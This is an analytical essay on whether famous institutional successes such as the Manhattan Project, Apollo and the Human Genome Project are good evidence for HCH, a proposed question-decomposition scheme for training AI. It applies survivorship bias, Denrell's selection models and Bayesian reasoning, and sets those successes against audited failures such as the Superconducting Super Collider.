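# Survivorship bias and failure rates of large projects as evidence about HCH

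## HCH and the argument from successful institutions

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a proposed procedure for answering questions that are too hard for one person. A person splits a question into smaller ones, hands those to copies of themselves, and uses the copies' answers to answer the original question. Each copy may do the same with the question it receives. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described HCH in 2016 as an idealization, a precise way of saying what a person would conclude with far more thought than one person can give. Nobody can build HCH literally because people can't be copied, but some proposed methods of training AI systems use it as a target.

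Part of the case for HCH is an analogy with successful institutions. Companies, space programmes and scientific collaborations divide labour among people with partial views, and so achieve things that no single member could. Perhaps a tree of copies can do the same. But the famous successes are a selected sample, and a fair count must also include the projects that companies abandon and the space programmes that overspend. How much these cases weaken the argument depends on what the successes must show to support HCH.

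### A small question tree

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, uses the defence of a computer network as its example. Suppose the person is Ruth, a network engineer (the details here are invented). She receives the question "How should we defend this network?" with a link to a list of the machines and their logs. She writes the three subquestions from OpenAI's example without trying to read the logs: what attacks threaten the servers, what attacks threaten the routers, and how the two might interact.

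The question about servers goes to a copy of Ruth. This copy has all of Ruth's training, but she sees only her own question and a link to the server logs. She has not seen the top question and does not know that anyone is asking about routers. She splits the work again, and one of her copies has to say whether a single log line looks suspicious. That copy answers in seconds that it does, because somebody logged in as administrator at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address. The copy above reads this answer along with others like it and writes a paragraph about the servers. Only that paragraph reaches the Ruth at the top, without the log lines, notes and discarded guesses behind it.

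The question of how attacks might interact is harder to delegate, because whoever gets it needs the findings on servers and routers. Ruth has to wait for those findings and include them in the question. Suppose one server accepts commands from any machine inside the building. The copy who looked only at servers thought this was ordinary and left it out of her paragraph, but combined with a weak router, it gives an attacker a way in. An interface is what one part of a divided job must know about another part to fit with it. Here the whole interface is her paragraph, which she wrote without knowing how it would be used.

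In a May talk, Ought (2018), a nonprofit that set out to test whether people can work this way, described a practical version. Each question gets its own workspace, staffed by a different person for perhaps 15 minutes. That person can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions, within a budget that controls the size of the tree of questions. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, though a message may contain a pointer to something too long to read, such as a book. The workspaces are isolated so that no understanding builds up unrecorded in somebody's head.

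*Factored Cognition*, Ought's overview of the project, describes a thought experiment in which a person gets 15 minutes and 100 equally capable copies, and each copy gets another 100. Nobody spends more than 15 minutes on the problem, however many layers the tree has. With three layers of copies, the tree holds about a million people and some 250,000 hours of work, or roughly 126 working years at 2,000 hours a year. With five layers, it holds over a million working years.

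### Why anyone wants it, and what it assumes

The motive for HCH is a difficulty in training AI. A system learns from a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones, and for many tasks people supply that signal by doing the task themselves or judging the system's attempts. Some tasks are too complicated for people to do either. OpenAI's examples were designing a transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large network.

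Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* explains the limits of two obvious ways around this. Training a system on human solutions limits it to the quality that people can already produce. Rewarding solutions that seem good teaches it to produce solutions that seem good, whether or not they are. HCH would offer answers that one person couldn't reach alone, built only from steps that a person took. Any bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed, which Ought called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point.

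Iterated amplification, the training method that borrows from HCH, avoids running the enormous tree. A person answers questions with the help of a few AI assistants, a model learns to reproduce what that small team does, and the improved model then serves as the assistant in the next round. Ought was willing to consider computations that required huge resources, as long as they were correct, because a trained model would later approximate them with far less computation.

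All of this rests on factored cognition, the idea that people can split hard thinking into small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. A decomposition is a particular way of splitting a problem and combining the answers. OpenAI assumed that a person given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it, and that a person can do the smallest pieces. Ought added the simplifying assumptions that all workers have the same background knowledge, have about 15 minutes, and want to help. The last assumption rules out principal-agent problems, which arise when the people doing a job want something different from the person who ordered it.

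As Ought pointed out, a question tree like HCH can run any algorithm, because each person can carry out one step of a program and pass the rest along. So if HCH fails on some problem, it is because people working in short shifts could not come up with the right procedure, not because the tree could not execute it.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who gave Ought's talk, said this might happen with an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A normal reader reaches it after solving many easier problems, with concepts and hunches that took weeks to form. A tree of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to replace all that with something written down, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how to do it. As a possible start, he suggested translating the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit statements of meaning that later workers could query.

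### The argument from institutions

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment in which programmers handed a problem on every ten minutes. They cite the economic precedent for task decomposition, which they say is "widely recognized as fundamental to modern economies". Their example is building an electric car, which divides into making the engine and battery, designing the steering controls and testing for safety. Each of those tasks divides again, down to jobs for individuals who may have a limited understanding of how their work relates to the car.

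With Ought's simplifying assumptions added, the argument looks like this at its strongest:

1. Organizations have finished work that none of their members could have done alone.
2. They did it by splitting the work, and then splitting the parts, until each piece was small enough for one person, who often understood little of the whole.
3. They managed this even though their members wanted different things, had different training and cost money. In HCH everyone has the same aims and the same knowledge, and the budget for extra copies can be very large.
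4. So a large enough HCH tree should be able to do at least the thinking that organizations do, and more as it grows.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines a precedent from Goldhaber and Evans with the point about shared aims and knowledge, which comes from Ought's idealized workers. Ought itself treated the conclusion as an open question that called for experiments. But the reconstruction is a fair account of why the precedent seems encouraging. It relies mainly on the comparison of handicaps, which makes the record of real organizations a lower bound on what HCH can do. A tree of cooperative copies should be able to do whatever a company can do with employees who quarrel and have to be paid.

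The premise about splitting is open to doubt. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that companies factor their problems badly. *Solving math problems by relay* itself contains a narrower reservation. In factored cognition, someone who knows nothing about the larger task should be able to solve a subtask, whereas in most real collaborations everyone on the team knows the overall goal. An engineer designing a car's steering knows that it is for a car and can ask how heavy the battery will be. A finished car is therefore good evidence that division of labour works among people who share a lot of context, but weaker evidence that it works among people who share almost none.

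### Three claims the successes might support

Even if the comparison with organizations is sound, someone who cites a moon landing or a car as evidence for HCH could be making any of three claims: that some hard problems can be decomposed, that most attempts of a given kind succeed, or that every subproblem that matters can be decomposed.

A single genuine case is enough to show that some hard problems can be decomposed, however many other projects fail. A project counts as such a case if it succeeded because the problem was decomposed. If three people at the centre held the entire design in their heads and everyone else filled in details, the case proves less than it seems to.

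The claim that most attempts succeed is about a base rate, the share of all attempts of a given kind that end in a given way. To estimate a base rate, one must choose a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare a new one. It is far from obvious whether a question tree belongs with software projects, research collaborations or megaprojects (very large projects, by convention those costing a billion dollars or more). In any of these classes, inferring the success rate from famous successes would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole population from the members that passed a selection. Ten celebrated successes might come from twelve attempts or from a thousand, a success rate of 83 percent or 1 percent, and one cannot tell which from the successes alone. Estimating the rate requires a list of attempts compiled without regard to how they ended.

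Testing the claim that every important subproblem can be decomposed requires a search for exceptions. Ought designed its experiments with this in mind. In a progress update from that December, Ought (2018) said it learned little from having participants work through questions that decomposition could clearly answer. It therefore added "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets, who answered those uninformative subquestions directly and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. Similarly, we learn very little when a car company builds one more car, but we would learn a lot from a problem on which an able, well-funded and well-motivated organization got stuck because it could find no way to divide the work.

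HCH can work as a general method only if nearly all important problems can be decomposed, not just some hard ones. Ought asked whether factored cognition could match a single person working over time on "essentially all important tasks", and then whether large enough trees could reach essentially any level of capability. In *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, Ought thought it reasonable to expect the universal claim to be false. If it were true, one simple procedure would match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and any task that now takes years of learning could be done without that learning. Ought kept the universal version as an aim because pursuing it might still lead to systems that scale well in practice.

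A user could require HCH to handle only a limited class of questions, but the subanswers would still have to be very reliable because an answer near the top depends on many of them. If it needs 100 subanswers and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being correct, all of them will be correct about 37 percent of the time. Extra copies of Ruth who check each other's work can improve these odds when the errors are careless mistakes, but they help much less when every copy lacks the same concept.

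Defenders can reply, with some force, that the person at the top does not need to know the right split in advance. Ought envisaged that she could first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?", spend a large part of the budget on answering that, and then carry out the approach that comes back. So HCH might be able to divide a problem that no one currently knows how to divide. But the tree also has to decompose the work of finding the approach, and that may be the hardest part. Ought judged that finding the right decomposition was substantially harder than doing the task in one of its own examples, which was to understand a sentence without relying on a native speaker's grasp of the language.

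Success rates also matter for HCH, but how much they matter depends on whether anyone can reliably check the result. If someone can, the only drawback of a method that fails nine times in ten is that the user may have to run it many times. Otherwise, the user has to trust whatever result it gives, and the success rate is most of the evidence that the result is right.

### Five outcomes that people call failure

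A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it counts as failures. A cost overrun is the amount by which actual cost exceeds the estimate made at a stated date, as a share of that estimate, so a bridge estimated at $1 billion that costs $1.5 billion has an overrun of 50 percent. A delay is measured the same way against the schedule. A project is cancelled when its owner abandons it before it delivers anything usable, and the cancellation rate is the share of started projects that end this way. A benefit shortfall is the amount by which a finished project delivers less than its backers forecast at approval, as when a railway carries half the forecast number of passengers. A project may also finish and deliver a wrong result that nobody notices, such as a spreadsheet with a faulty formula that a company keeps using to make decisions. A single project can have several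 of these problems, and one that ran far over budget may still have done exactly what its owners wanted.

Overruns and delays are in themselves the least damaging failures for HCH, because its proponents are willing to imagine so much computation. But they can show that a task was decomposed badly. If a project's costs tripled because the parts did not fit and the engineers had to redo them, then the original split was wrong, and people repaired it, probably by talking to each other at length. An HCH tree would have to make the same repair through written questions and answers.

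In HCH, the counterpart of a cancelled project is a tree that uses up its budget without producing an answer. Whoever asked the question can see that the tree failed. In Ought's formal version of the problem, for example, a worker who runs out of time returns the message "timeout". The counterpart of a benefit shortfall would be a correct answer that helps less than the user hoped.

The serious failures are wrong results that nobody notices. Everyone can see that a rocket has failed to reach orbit, but bad advice on how to invest $100,000 for the most social good, one of Ought's sample tasks, can read just as well as good advice. Ought acknowledged that for complex tasks, a person cannot look at two proposed solutions and decide which is better. Project records can contain costs, dates, cancellations and sometimes benefits, but they are a poor guide to unnoticed failures because they include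 an error only after somebody has found it.

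## What selected successes can and cannot prove

Suppose organizations start 1,000 large projects and 300 succeed. Writers and lecturers retell half of the successes, or 150, but only one in twenty of the 700 failures, or 35. Of these 185 stories, 81 percent end in success, although only 30 percent of the projects succeeded. Someone who learns about large projects from these stories will greatly overestimate the success rate, even if every story is accurate.

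The size of the error depends on how much more readily people retell a success than a failure. Here they retell 50 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, a ratio of ten to one. The true record is 3 successes for every 7 failures, so a listener hears about 30 successes for every 7 failures, or 81 percent successes. A listener who knew the ratio could divide the odds by ten and recover the true rate, but hardly anyone knows the ratio for large projects. If people retold both kinds equally often, the 81 percent would be accurate. If they retold successes fifty times as readily, the true rate would be about 8 percent.

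*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) recounts the standard illustration of survivorship bias. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald analysed damage to planes that had returned from combat missions. The right inference was to reinforce the areas where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back, even though reinforcing the damaged areas would have seemed natural.

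Finance researchers have measured survivorship bias, since they can trace funds that closed. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* cites a 1996 estimate by Elton, Gruber and Blake that the bias inflates the measured returns of mutual funds by 1.4 percent a year. Over twenty years, that makes the final value of an investment look roughly 30 percent too high.

### Why the riskier practice looks better

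Selection also distorts beliefs about what causes success. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) points out that organizations learn by watching others. They can watch only survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those.

*Perspective—Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a later paper that he co-wrote, restates the core of his model. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Organizations can differ in the mean of that distribution and in its variance, which measures how widely results scatter around the mean. Any organization that performs below a fixed threshold disappears, and an observer sees only the rest. In this model, the survivors' average performance rises with the variance even when the mean stays the same, because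 a higher variance makes very good and very bad results more common by the same amount, but the very bad ones disappear.

In this worked example, two practices both have a mean performance of zero, but the cautious one has a standard deviation of 1 and the risky one has a standard deviation of 3. Firms that score below minus 1 disappear. The table also includes a third practice, which is as risky as the second but has a lower mean.

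| Practice | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of firms that survive | Average of survivors | Firms per 1,000 that score above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 1 |
| Risky | 0 | 3 | 63% | 1.80 | 159 |
| Risky and worse | −1 | 3 | 50% | 1.39 | 91 |

Someone who compares only the surviving firms will recommend the first risky practice, since its surviving users average 1.80 against 0.29 for the cautious practice. But that comparison leaves out the firms that the risky practice wiped out, which were more than a third of those that tried it. The second risky practice is worse on average than the cautious one and wipes out half its users, yet its survivors also look far better. Studying only outstanding companies skews the sample further. If equal numbers of firms start with the cautious practice and the first risky one, about 99 in every 100 firms that score above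 3 will have used the risky one.

The reversal depends on a difference in variance. If two practices both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0 and 1, survivors of the better one still look better, though the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.77. So comparing survivors can be informative when the practices are about equally risky, but that is hard to check from the survivors alone.

Denrell concluded that unreliable practices, uninformed practices and practices that concentrate resources will tend to look superior among existing organizations. Concentration is the easiest of these to illustrate with the numbers above. A firm that stakes everything on one project with a standard deviation of 3 is following the risky practice. If it spreads the same money evenly over nine independent projects of that kind, the standard deviation of its average result falls from 3 to 1, and it becomes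 the cautious firm. This casts doubt on the common business-book advice that a company should focus on a single core business. Denrell replied that Kodak and Xerox were focused companies too, according to Krakovsky's (2004) article on his research.

In the same article, Denrell says the idea came from a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. It struck Denrell that a person would need the same traits to fail spectacularly, since a persistent and persuasive leader will spend much more of other people's money on a bad project before it stops.

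An ambitious division of labour might be a risky practice in this sense. An organization that splits a job into hundreds of specialized parts gets something no small team could have made if the parts fit, but may have nothing usable if they don't. A small team with modest aims avoids both extremes. Anyone who compares only the finished products will overrate the ambitious split, even if the two approaches do equally well on average. This is a conjecture, and Denrell's model doesn't show that it is true of large projects. But it is one way that the institutions that seem to be the strongest evidence for HCH could be misleading.

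### Practices that successes and failures share

According to Krakovsky, Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Unsuccessful executives do too, so the habit cannot explain the difference between them.

A project that needs ten million hours of work has to divide them among many people, whether it succeeds or fails. Because successful and failed projects both divide their labour, division of labour cannot explain why one project went well and another badly.

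A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total, so nobody could have done a ten-million-hour job alone. This is good evidence that division of labour was necessary, and it doesn't depend on comparing successes with failures. But it only shows that people divided the hours. HCH also has to divide the understanding, which they may not have done.

There is a condition under which successes alone do reveal what goes with success. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. If a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, then success is more likely with the feature than without it. The theorem also gives the size of the effect:

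P(success | feature) / P(success) = P(feature | success) / P(feature)

Suppose that 60 percent of successful projects had a full-time chief designer, compared with 40 percent of all projects. The ratio of these percentages is 1.5, so if 30 percent of all projects succeed, 45 percent of those with a chief designer do. For division of labour, both percentages are close to 100, so the ratio is about 1. We therefore couldn't learn whether dividing labour raises a large project's chance of success, even from a perfectly fair sample of successes.

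Large projects differ in how much their workers know about the whole, and HCH depends on people being able to work well with very little of that knowledge. If projects whose workers knew little about the whole succeeded as often as those where everyone was briefed, that would be evidence for HCH that divided labour alone cannot provide.

Real success stories rarely meet the condition. Lifchits and colleagues point out that people who write success stories usually select twice, once for success and once for the feature they want to discuss. In one of their illustrations, 4 of the 5 successes a writer picked have the feature, but only 6 of all 17 successes do, and it is more common among the failures than among the successes. Any famous project has many features, such as a generous budget, a firm deadline, a client who knew what it wanted and a designer who held the plan together. Someone who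 wants support for HCH will pick out the division of labour, but the same project can be used to argue for strong leadership.

Selected examples seem to sway people even when they know about the selection. Lifchits and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants bet on a company founded by either a college graduate or a college dropout, and won a dollar if that company was worth more than $1 billion. Some first saw five successful companies, including Spotify, with founders who had graduated, while others saw the same companies with co-founders who had dropped out. The analysis included only participants who correctly answered questions about the bias in the examples and acknowledged that the new company would come from a representative database. Even so, those who saw dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than those who saw graduates. Most reported medium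 or high confidence, and many wrote explanations of why dropouts, or graduates, make better founders.

The researchers removed the storytelling that normally comes with such examples, so they expected real success stories to have a larger effect. A table of five names is a weak stimulus compared with a film about a moon landing.

### What a famous success does to the odds

Bayes' theorem also gives a way to calculate how much a famous success should change someone's mind. After new evidence, the odds of one hypothesis against another equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

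One hypothesis is that attempts to decompose hard problems usually work, say 70 percent of the time, and a second is that they rarely work, say 5 percent of the time. The evidence is that somebody can point to a famous success. For simplicity, suppose attempts are independent and every success becomes famous.

If people have made only ten attempts, at least one success is practically certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of 40 percent under the second. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so a success is useful evidence. With 100 attempts, the probability under the second hypothesis rises to 99.4 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.006. Someone who gave the first hypothesis a probability of 50 percent should then raise it only to 50.15 percent. Citing more famous successes hardly helps when there have been many attempts, because we should expect about 50 successes in 1,000 attempts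 even if the pessimistic second hypothesis is true.

Suppose that the same person had instead picked one attempt at random, without knowing how it ended, and found that it had succeeded. The likelihood ratio would be 70 divided by 5, or 14, and the probability of the first hypothesis would rise from 50 to 93 percent. Even if the project were the same in both cases, it would be much stronger evidence in the second, because a random pick could easily have been a failure.

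Famous successes are evidence against extremely low success rates. If one attempt in a million worked and people had made 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 percent. Selected examples can also be good evidence when the person using them knows how they were selected. Lifchits and colleagues note that researchers who study a rare outcome sometimes collect many cases of it, add a random sample of cases where it did not happen, and then correct statistically for overrepresenting the rare outcome. Someone who has heard of many failures may make a similar correction in their head, though much less accurately.

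Survivorship bias does not matter when the opposing hypothesis is that no hard problem can be decomposed. A genuine success has zero probability under that hypothesis, so a single one refutes it.

Selection can still mislead us if a few people at the centre did all the thinking. Suppose 100 projects succeeded that way, none succeeded by dividing the thinking, and each has a 3 percent chance of being mistaken for a success of divided thinking. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one will be mistaken for such a success, and advocates will cite it. An existence proof therefore requires a close look at how people did the work, for the Apollo programme as much as for less famous projects.

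Large projects are a selected sample for testing the claim that every important subproblem can be decomposed, because organizations don't usually fund one until somebody has a plan for dividing the work. Problems that nobody can see how to divide tend never to become projects, so they appear among neither the successes nor the failures. Even a complete register of projects would therefore give the success rate only for problems that looked divisible at the start. HCH as a general method would also have to handle the others.

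### Whether the survivors really are better

A defender of the argument from institutions can accept all this and reply that selection is useful. If bad ways of organizing work die out, the surviving organizations may be the ones that have found good ways. A designer of HCH wants to copy the best practice available, so the average of all attempts, including the incompetent ones, is the wrong guide to what HCH could do.

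Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the classic argument of this kind in 1984. They held that formal organizations are better than other groups that act together at performing reliably and at giving a rational account of what they did, and that customers, investors and members value both. To perform reliably, an organization has to reproduce its own structure from one day to the next, which makes the structure hard to change. Selection for reliability therefore also favours inertia. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) formalizes part of this argument as a theorem that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time. The selection is stronger when the organizations' structures are intricate and opaque.

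If selection favours organizations that can do the same thing again, long-lived organizations are evidence of more than luck. An airline or a hospital that has survived for decades has probably found ways to divide labour that work under pressure, with ordinary staff. This supports HCH, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the evidence comes from repeated work and the main use of HCH is supposed to be answering questions that nobody has answered before.

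Survival may also be weak evidence of skill. Older organizations often fail at a lower rate than younger ones, and either learning or chance could produce this pattern. *Perspective—Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal that produces it with no learning and no differences in skill. In the model, an organization's capital rises and falls at random, and the organization closes when its capital hits a lower limit.

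Chance alone can produce this effect. Imagine that each firm starts with two units of capital, gains or loses one unit a year on a coin toss, and closes at zero. In the first two years, 25 percent of the firms close. About 17 percent of the remaining firms close in the next two years, and 12.5 percent of those still open close in the two years after that. The older firms are safer only because those still open have, on average, more capital than they started with.

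In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) asked whether the firms that survive selection are more skilled. They simulated 50 firms at a time. Each firm's performance was its skill plus luck. High skill counted as 1 and low skill as 0, and on average half of new firms had high skill. In every period, the worst-performing tenth of firms closed and new firms replaced them.

When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms among the survivors rose over time. The share rose at first but later fell back towards one half when each firm drew its luck once, for life, from a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. In that case, firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

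The odds form explains this result. With normal luck, a firm that performs at 5 is about 90 times as likely to have high skill as low skill. With the fat-tailed luck in the simulation, a firm that performs at 2 is 2.5 times as likely to have high skill, but one that performs at 100 is only 1.02 times as likely. A score of 100 must be almost entirely luck, and one unit of skill barely changes its probability. Only firms with extreme scores last through many rounds of selection, so survival is the weakest evidence of skill for the longest-lived firms.

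Denrell and colleagues also found that the problem went away when firms drew new luck in every period. Selection then raised the share of skilled firms throughout, even with fat tails. This suggests that survival is the strongest evidence of skill when an organization has done similar work thousands of times with fresh luck each time, because it has then passed something like thousands of separate tests. A single enormous project is closer to one draw, so a spectacular success may reflect an unusual opportunity more than an unusually good way of dividing the work. *A normative theory of luck* reviews a model in which the most successful can have less merit than those just below them, because exceptional success tends to come from exceptional circumstances.

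Selection among organizations is also slow. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary theories of strategy, points out that founding, failure and change within organizations all take time, so the organizations that exist at any moment may not be the ones that selection would eventually leave. Selection hardly begins for one-off projects such as canals and stadiums, because they don't compete over several generations. It may act on the contractors who build them, but not on a team that forms for one job and then disbands.

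### When failures get the attention

So far the examples have assumed that people hear more about successes, which is truer of business books than of newspapers. A bridge that opens on time gets a little local coverage, while one that opens five years late can stay in the news throughout the delay. If reporters cover half of the 700 failures in the first example and one in twenty of the 300 successes, their readers hear about 350 failures and 15 successes. They will think that about 4 percent of large projects succeed, when the true rate is still 30 percent.

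A list of notorious failures does not correct the bias in a list of famous successes. Someone who argues against HCH from cancelled software and half-built railways may be making the same mistake as someone who argues for it from moon landings. Combining the lists would cancel the two errors only by luck, because the proportion of successes to failures would depend on how many stories each source happens to supply.

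Accounts of failure are also unreliable about causes. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) gives the example of Dell, which *Fortune* ranked first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, Dell's results had slumped and its founder had removed the chief executive. *Business Week* then blamed complacency about Dell's business model, and observers took an unsuccessful acquisition as evidence of hubris.

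Denrell makes a similar complaint in Krakovsky's article, that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. The outcome can also shape how people describe divided labour. Historians can praise a successful project for the clean separation between its teams, when an inquiry could have blamed the same teams for working in silos if the project had failed. Anyone who wants to know whether the separation helped would need a description of it written before the outcome was known.

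## Case histories of celebrated successes and comparable failures

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project are among the most often cited successes of large-scale division of labour. Case histories can't give a success rate, but they can show who did the thinking and how much of the whole project those people knew. Three American failures of similar ambition, all with public audits, help show which features of the successes were unusual.

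### The Manhattan Project

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history of the first atomic bombs, records an estimate of $50–100 million from November 1941. This covered only the separation of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. The plan that President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemized $500 million, and by the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a slightly lower total of $1.89 billion through 1945. Of that, 63 percent went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21 percent to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

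General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, hired firms such as DuPont and Tennessee Eastman to build and operate the plants. The leaders also paid for rival solutions. In May 1942 a scientific committee compared four ways of making bomb material: centrifuges, gaseous diffusion (which forces uranium gas through a very fine barrier), electromagnetic separation, and a reactor that turns uranium into plutonium. The committee couldn't pick a winner and recommended all four. The project dropped the centrifuge in November because parts of the test model kept breaking. Chemists worked on four ways of extracting plutonium, and Los Alamos worked on two ways of setting off a bomb.

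Most of these efforts ran into serious trouble. The first electromagnetic unit was built without a pilot plant, and Groves had to shut it down in December 1943 after rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted its magnets. Workers started building the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make a usable barrier. In July 1944 Los Alamos abandoned its plutonium gun, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, because reactor-made plutonium contained an isotope that would set the bomb off too early. That September the first Hanford reactor shut down within two days of starting because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons. The reactor was usable only because DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the company was too cautious.

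The project's leaders also kept changing how they divided the work. The uranium plants were originally competing projects, each meant to produce bomb-grade material alone. When that looked doubtful, Groves turned them into stages of one process, with gaseous diffusion doing part of the enrichment and the electromagnetic plant finishing it. Engineers then had to redesign equipment for a different feed. In 1943, Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected, so Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic complex.

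Liquid thermal diffusion, another uranium process, shows the harm of keeping groups apart. The physicist Philip Abelson was developing it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. Reviewers looked at his work in 1942 and 1943 and decided that the process was too slow or too poorly understood to replace the other methods. By 1944 the useful question was whether Abelson could supply slightly enriched uranium for the other plants to finish. Groves had not kept up with the Navy's progress, and he learned of this possibility from a letter by Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. He then gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running. In a question tree, the old negative answer could have stayed in place until somebody who understood both problems thought to ask again.

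### Apollo

The size of Apollo's cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which draws on a biography of NASA's administrator James Webb, the first projection in 1961 was $10 billion. Webb objected that it assumed everything would work every time. His staff raised it to $13 billion, and he told Congress to expect upwards of $20 billion. *A new accounting for Apollo*, by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, reconstructs the programme's accounts from old budget documents. It gives $20.6 billion for direct research and development, and $25.8 billion with facilities and overhead included. That total is 158 percent above the first projection, 98 percent above the second, and 29 percent above the $20 billion Webb gave Congress.

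NASA divided the work on Apollo mainly by vehicle. North American Aviation built the command and service modules, Grumman built the lunar module, and several firms built the stages of the Saturn V rocket. NASA considered flying straight to the lunar surface, assembling a ship in Earth orbit, or sending down a small lander that would rejoin the main ship in lunar orbit. It compared these options largely on paper, chose the small lander in 1962, and built only that. So, unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo did not fund full-scale alternatives to its main design.

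A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967. In 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and NASA's review board traced the accident to a mismatch between the tank's heaters and their protective switches. The heaters had to run on 65 volts at the launch site, but the switches were built to an older 28-volt specification. During a long heating operation before launch, the switches failed and the heat damaged the wiring. The supplier, the main contractor and NASA had all missed the mismatch.

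NASA made programme offices with their own systems engineers responsible for fitting Apollo's parts together. After the Apollo 1 fire, George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme in Houston, chaired a board that ruled on proposed changes. The board included senior engineers, the head of the department that oversaw the astronaut office, and managers from the contractors, so it brought together people who knew how a change to one part might affect the others.

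### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) gives the original projection as $3 billion over 15 years. The project finished in 2003, and NHGRI describes it as two years early and under budget. The date is easy to confirm, but the cost is less clear. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to $3.8 billion between 1988 and 2003 for American funding alone. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real overrun was smaller than it looks, and there may have been none.

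Twenty universities and research centres in six countries shared the sequencing of the human genome. miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project* explains that most of the sequencing started from long fragments of human DNA that bacteria had copied. If each fragment held 150,000 letters, 20,000 fragments would cover the genome once, but the project needed more because the fragments had to overlap. A centre could read its fragments without knowing what any other centre had found. The overlaps then helped show where each fragment belonged.

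The Human Genome Project had earlier used longer fragments copied in yeast, but many of these wrongly joined DNA from different parts of the genome. In 1998 a private company, Celera, started a competing effort that broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to reassemble it. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000.

The centres shared information as they worked. Leaders of the largest ones held weekly conference calls, and the participants had agreed at a 1996 meeting in Bermuda to publish new sequence within about a day. In 2000 Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote the program that assembled the public draft.

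### Three failures of similar ambition

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator. Its official cost estimate rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A month after that report, GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put the total above $11 billion. The official figure had left out $1.2 billion that the Energy Department expected others to pay, and yearly limits on funding were adding $1.6–2.4 billion by stretching out construction. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main contractor still lacked a fully working system for tracking cost and schedule. The Energy Department strongly disputed the auditors' criticisms, according to the American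 Institute of Physics bulletin *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993).

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug 14 miles of tunnel but before the accelerator was built. CERN, the European physics laboratory, later built the Large Hadron Collider with a similar division of labour, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, so the cancellation is not evidence that nobody could divide the problem.

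The Advanced Automation System was the Federal Aviation Administration's attempt to replace air traffic controllers' computers and workstations. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992) reports that the agency expected in 1983 to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996. By 1992 the cost had doubled and the schedule had slipped by six years. GAO's *Advanced Automation System* attributes the problems to an overambitious plan, weak oversight of the software and changing requirements, some of which the agency was slow to settle. The agency restructured the programme in 1994 and kept parts of it. IT Law Wiki's *Advanced Automation System* says that $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion spent bought nothing useful, but a wiki is weak support for such an exact figure.

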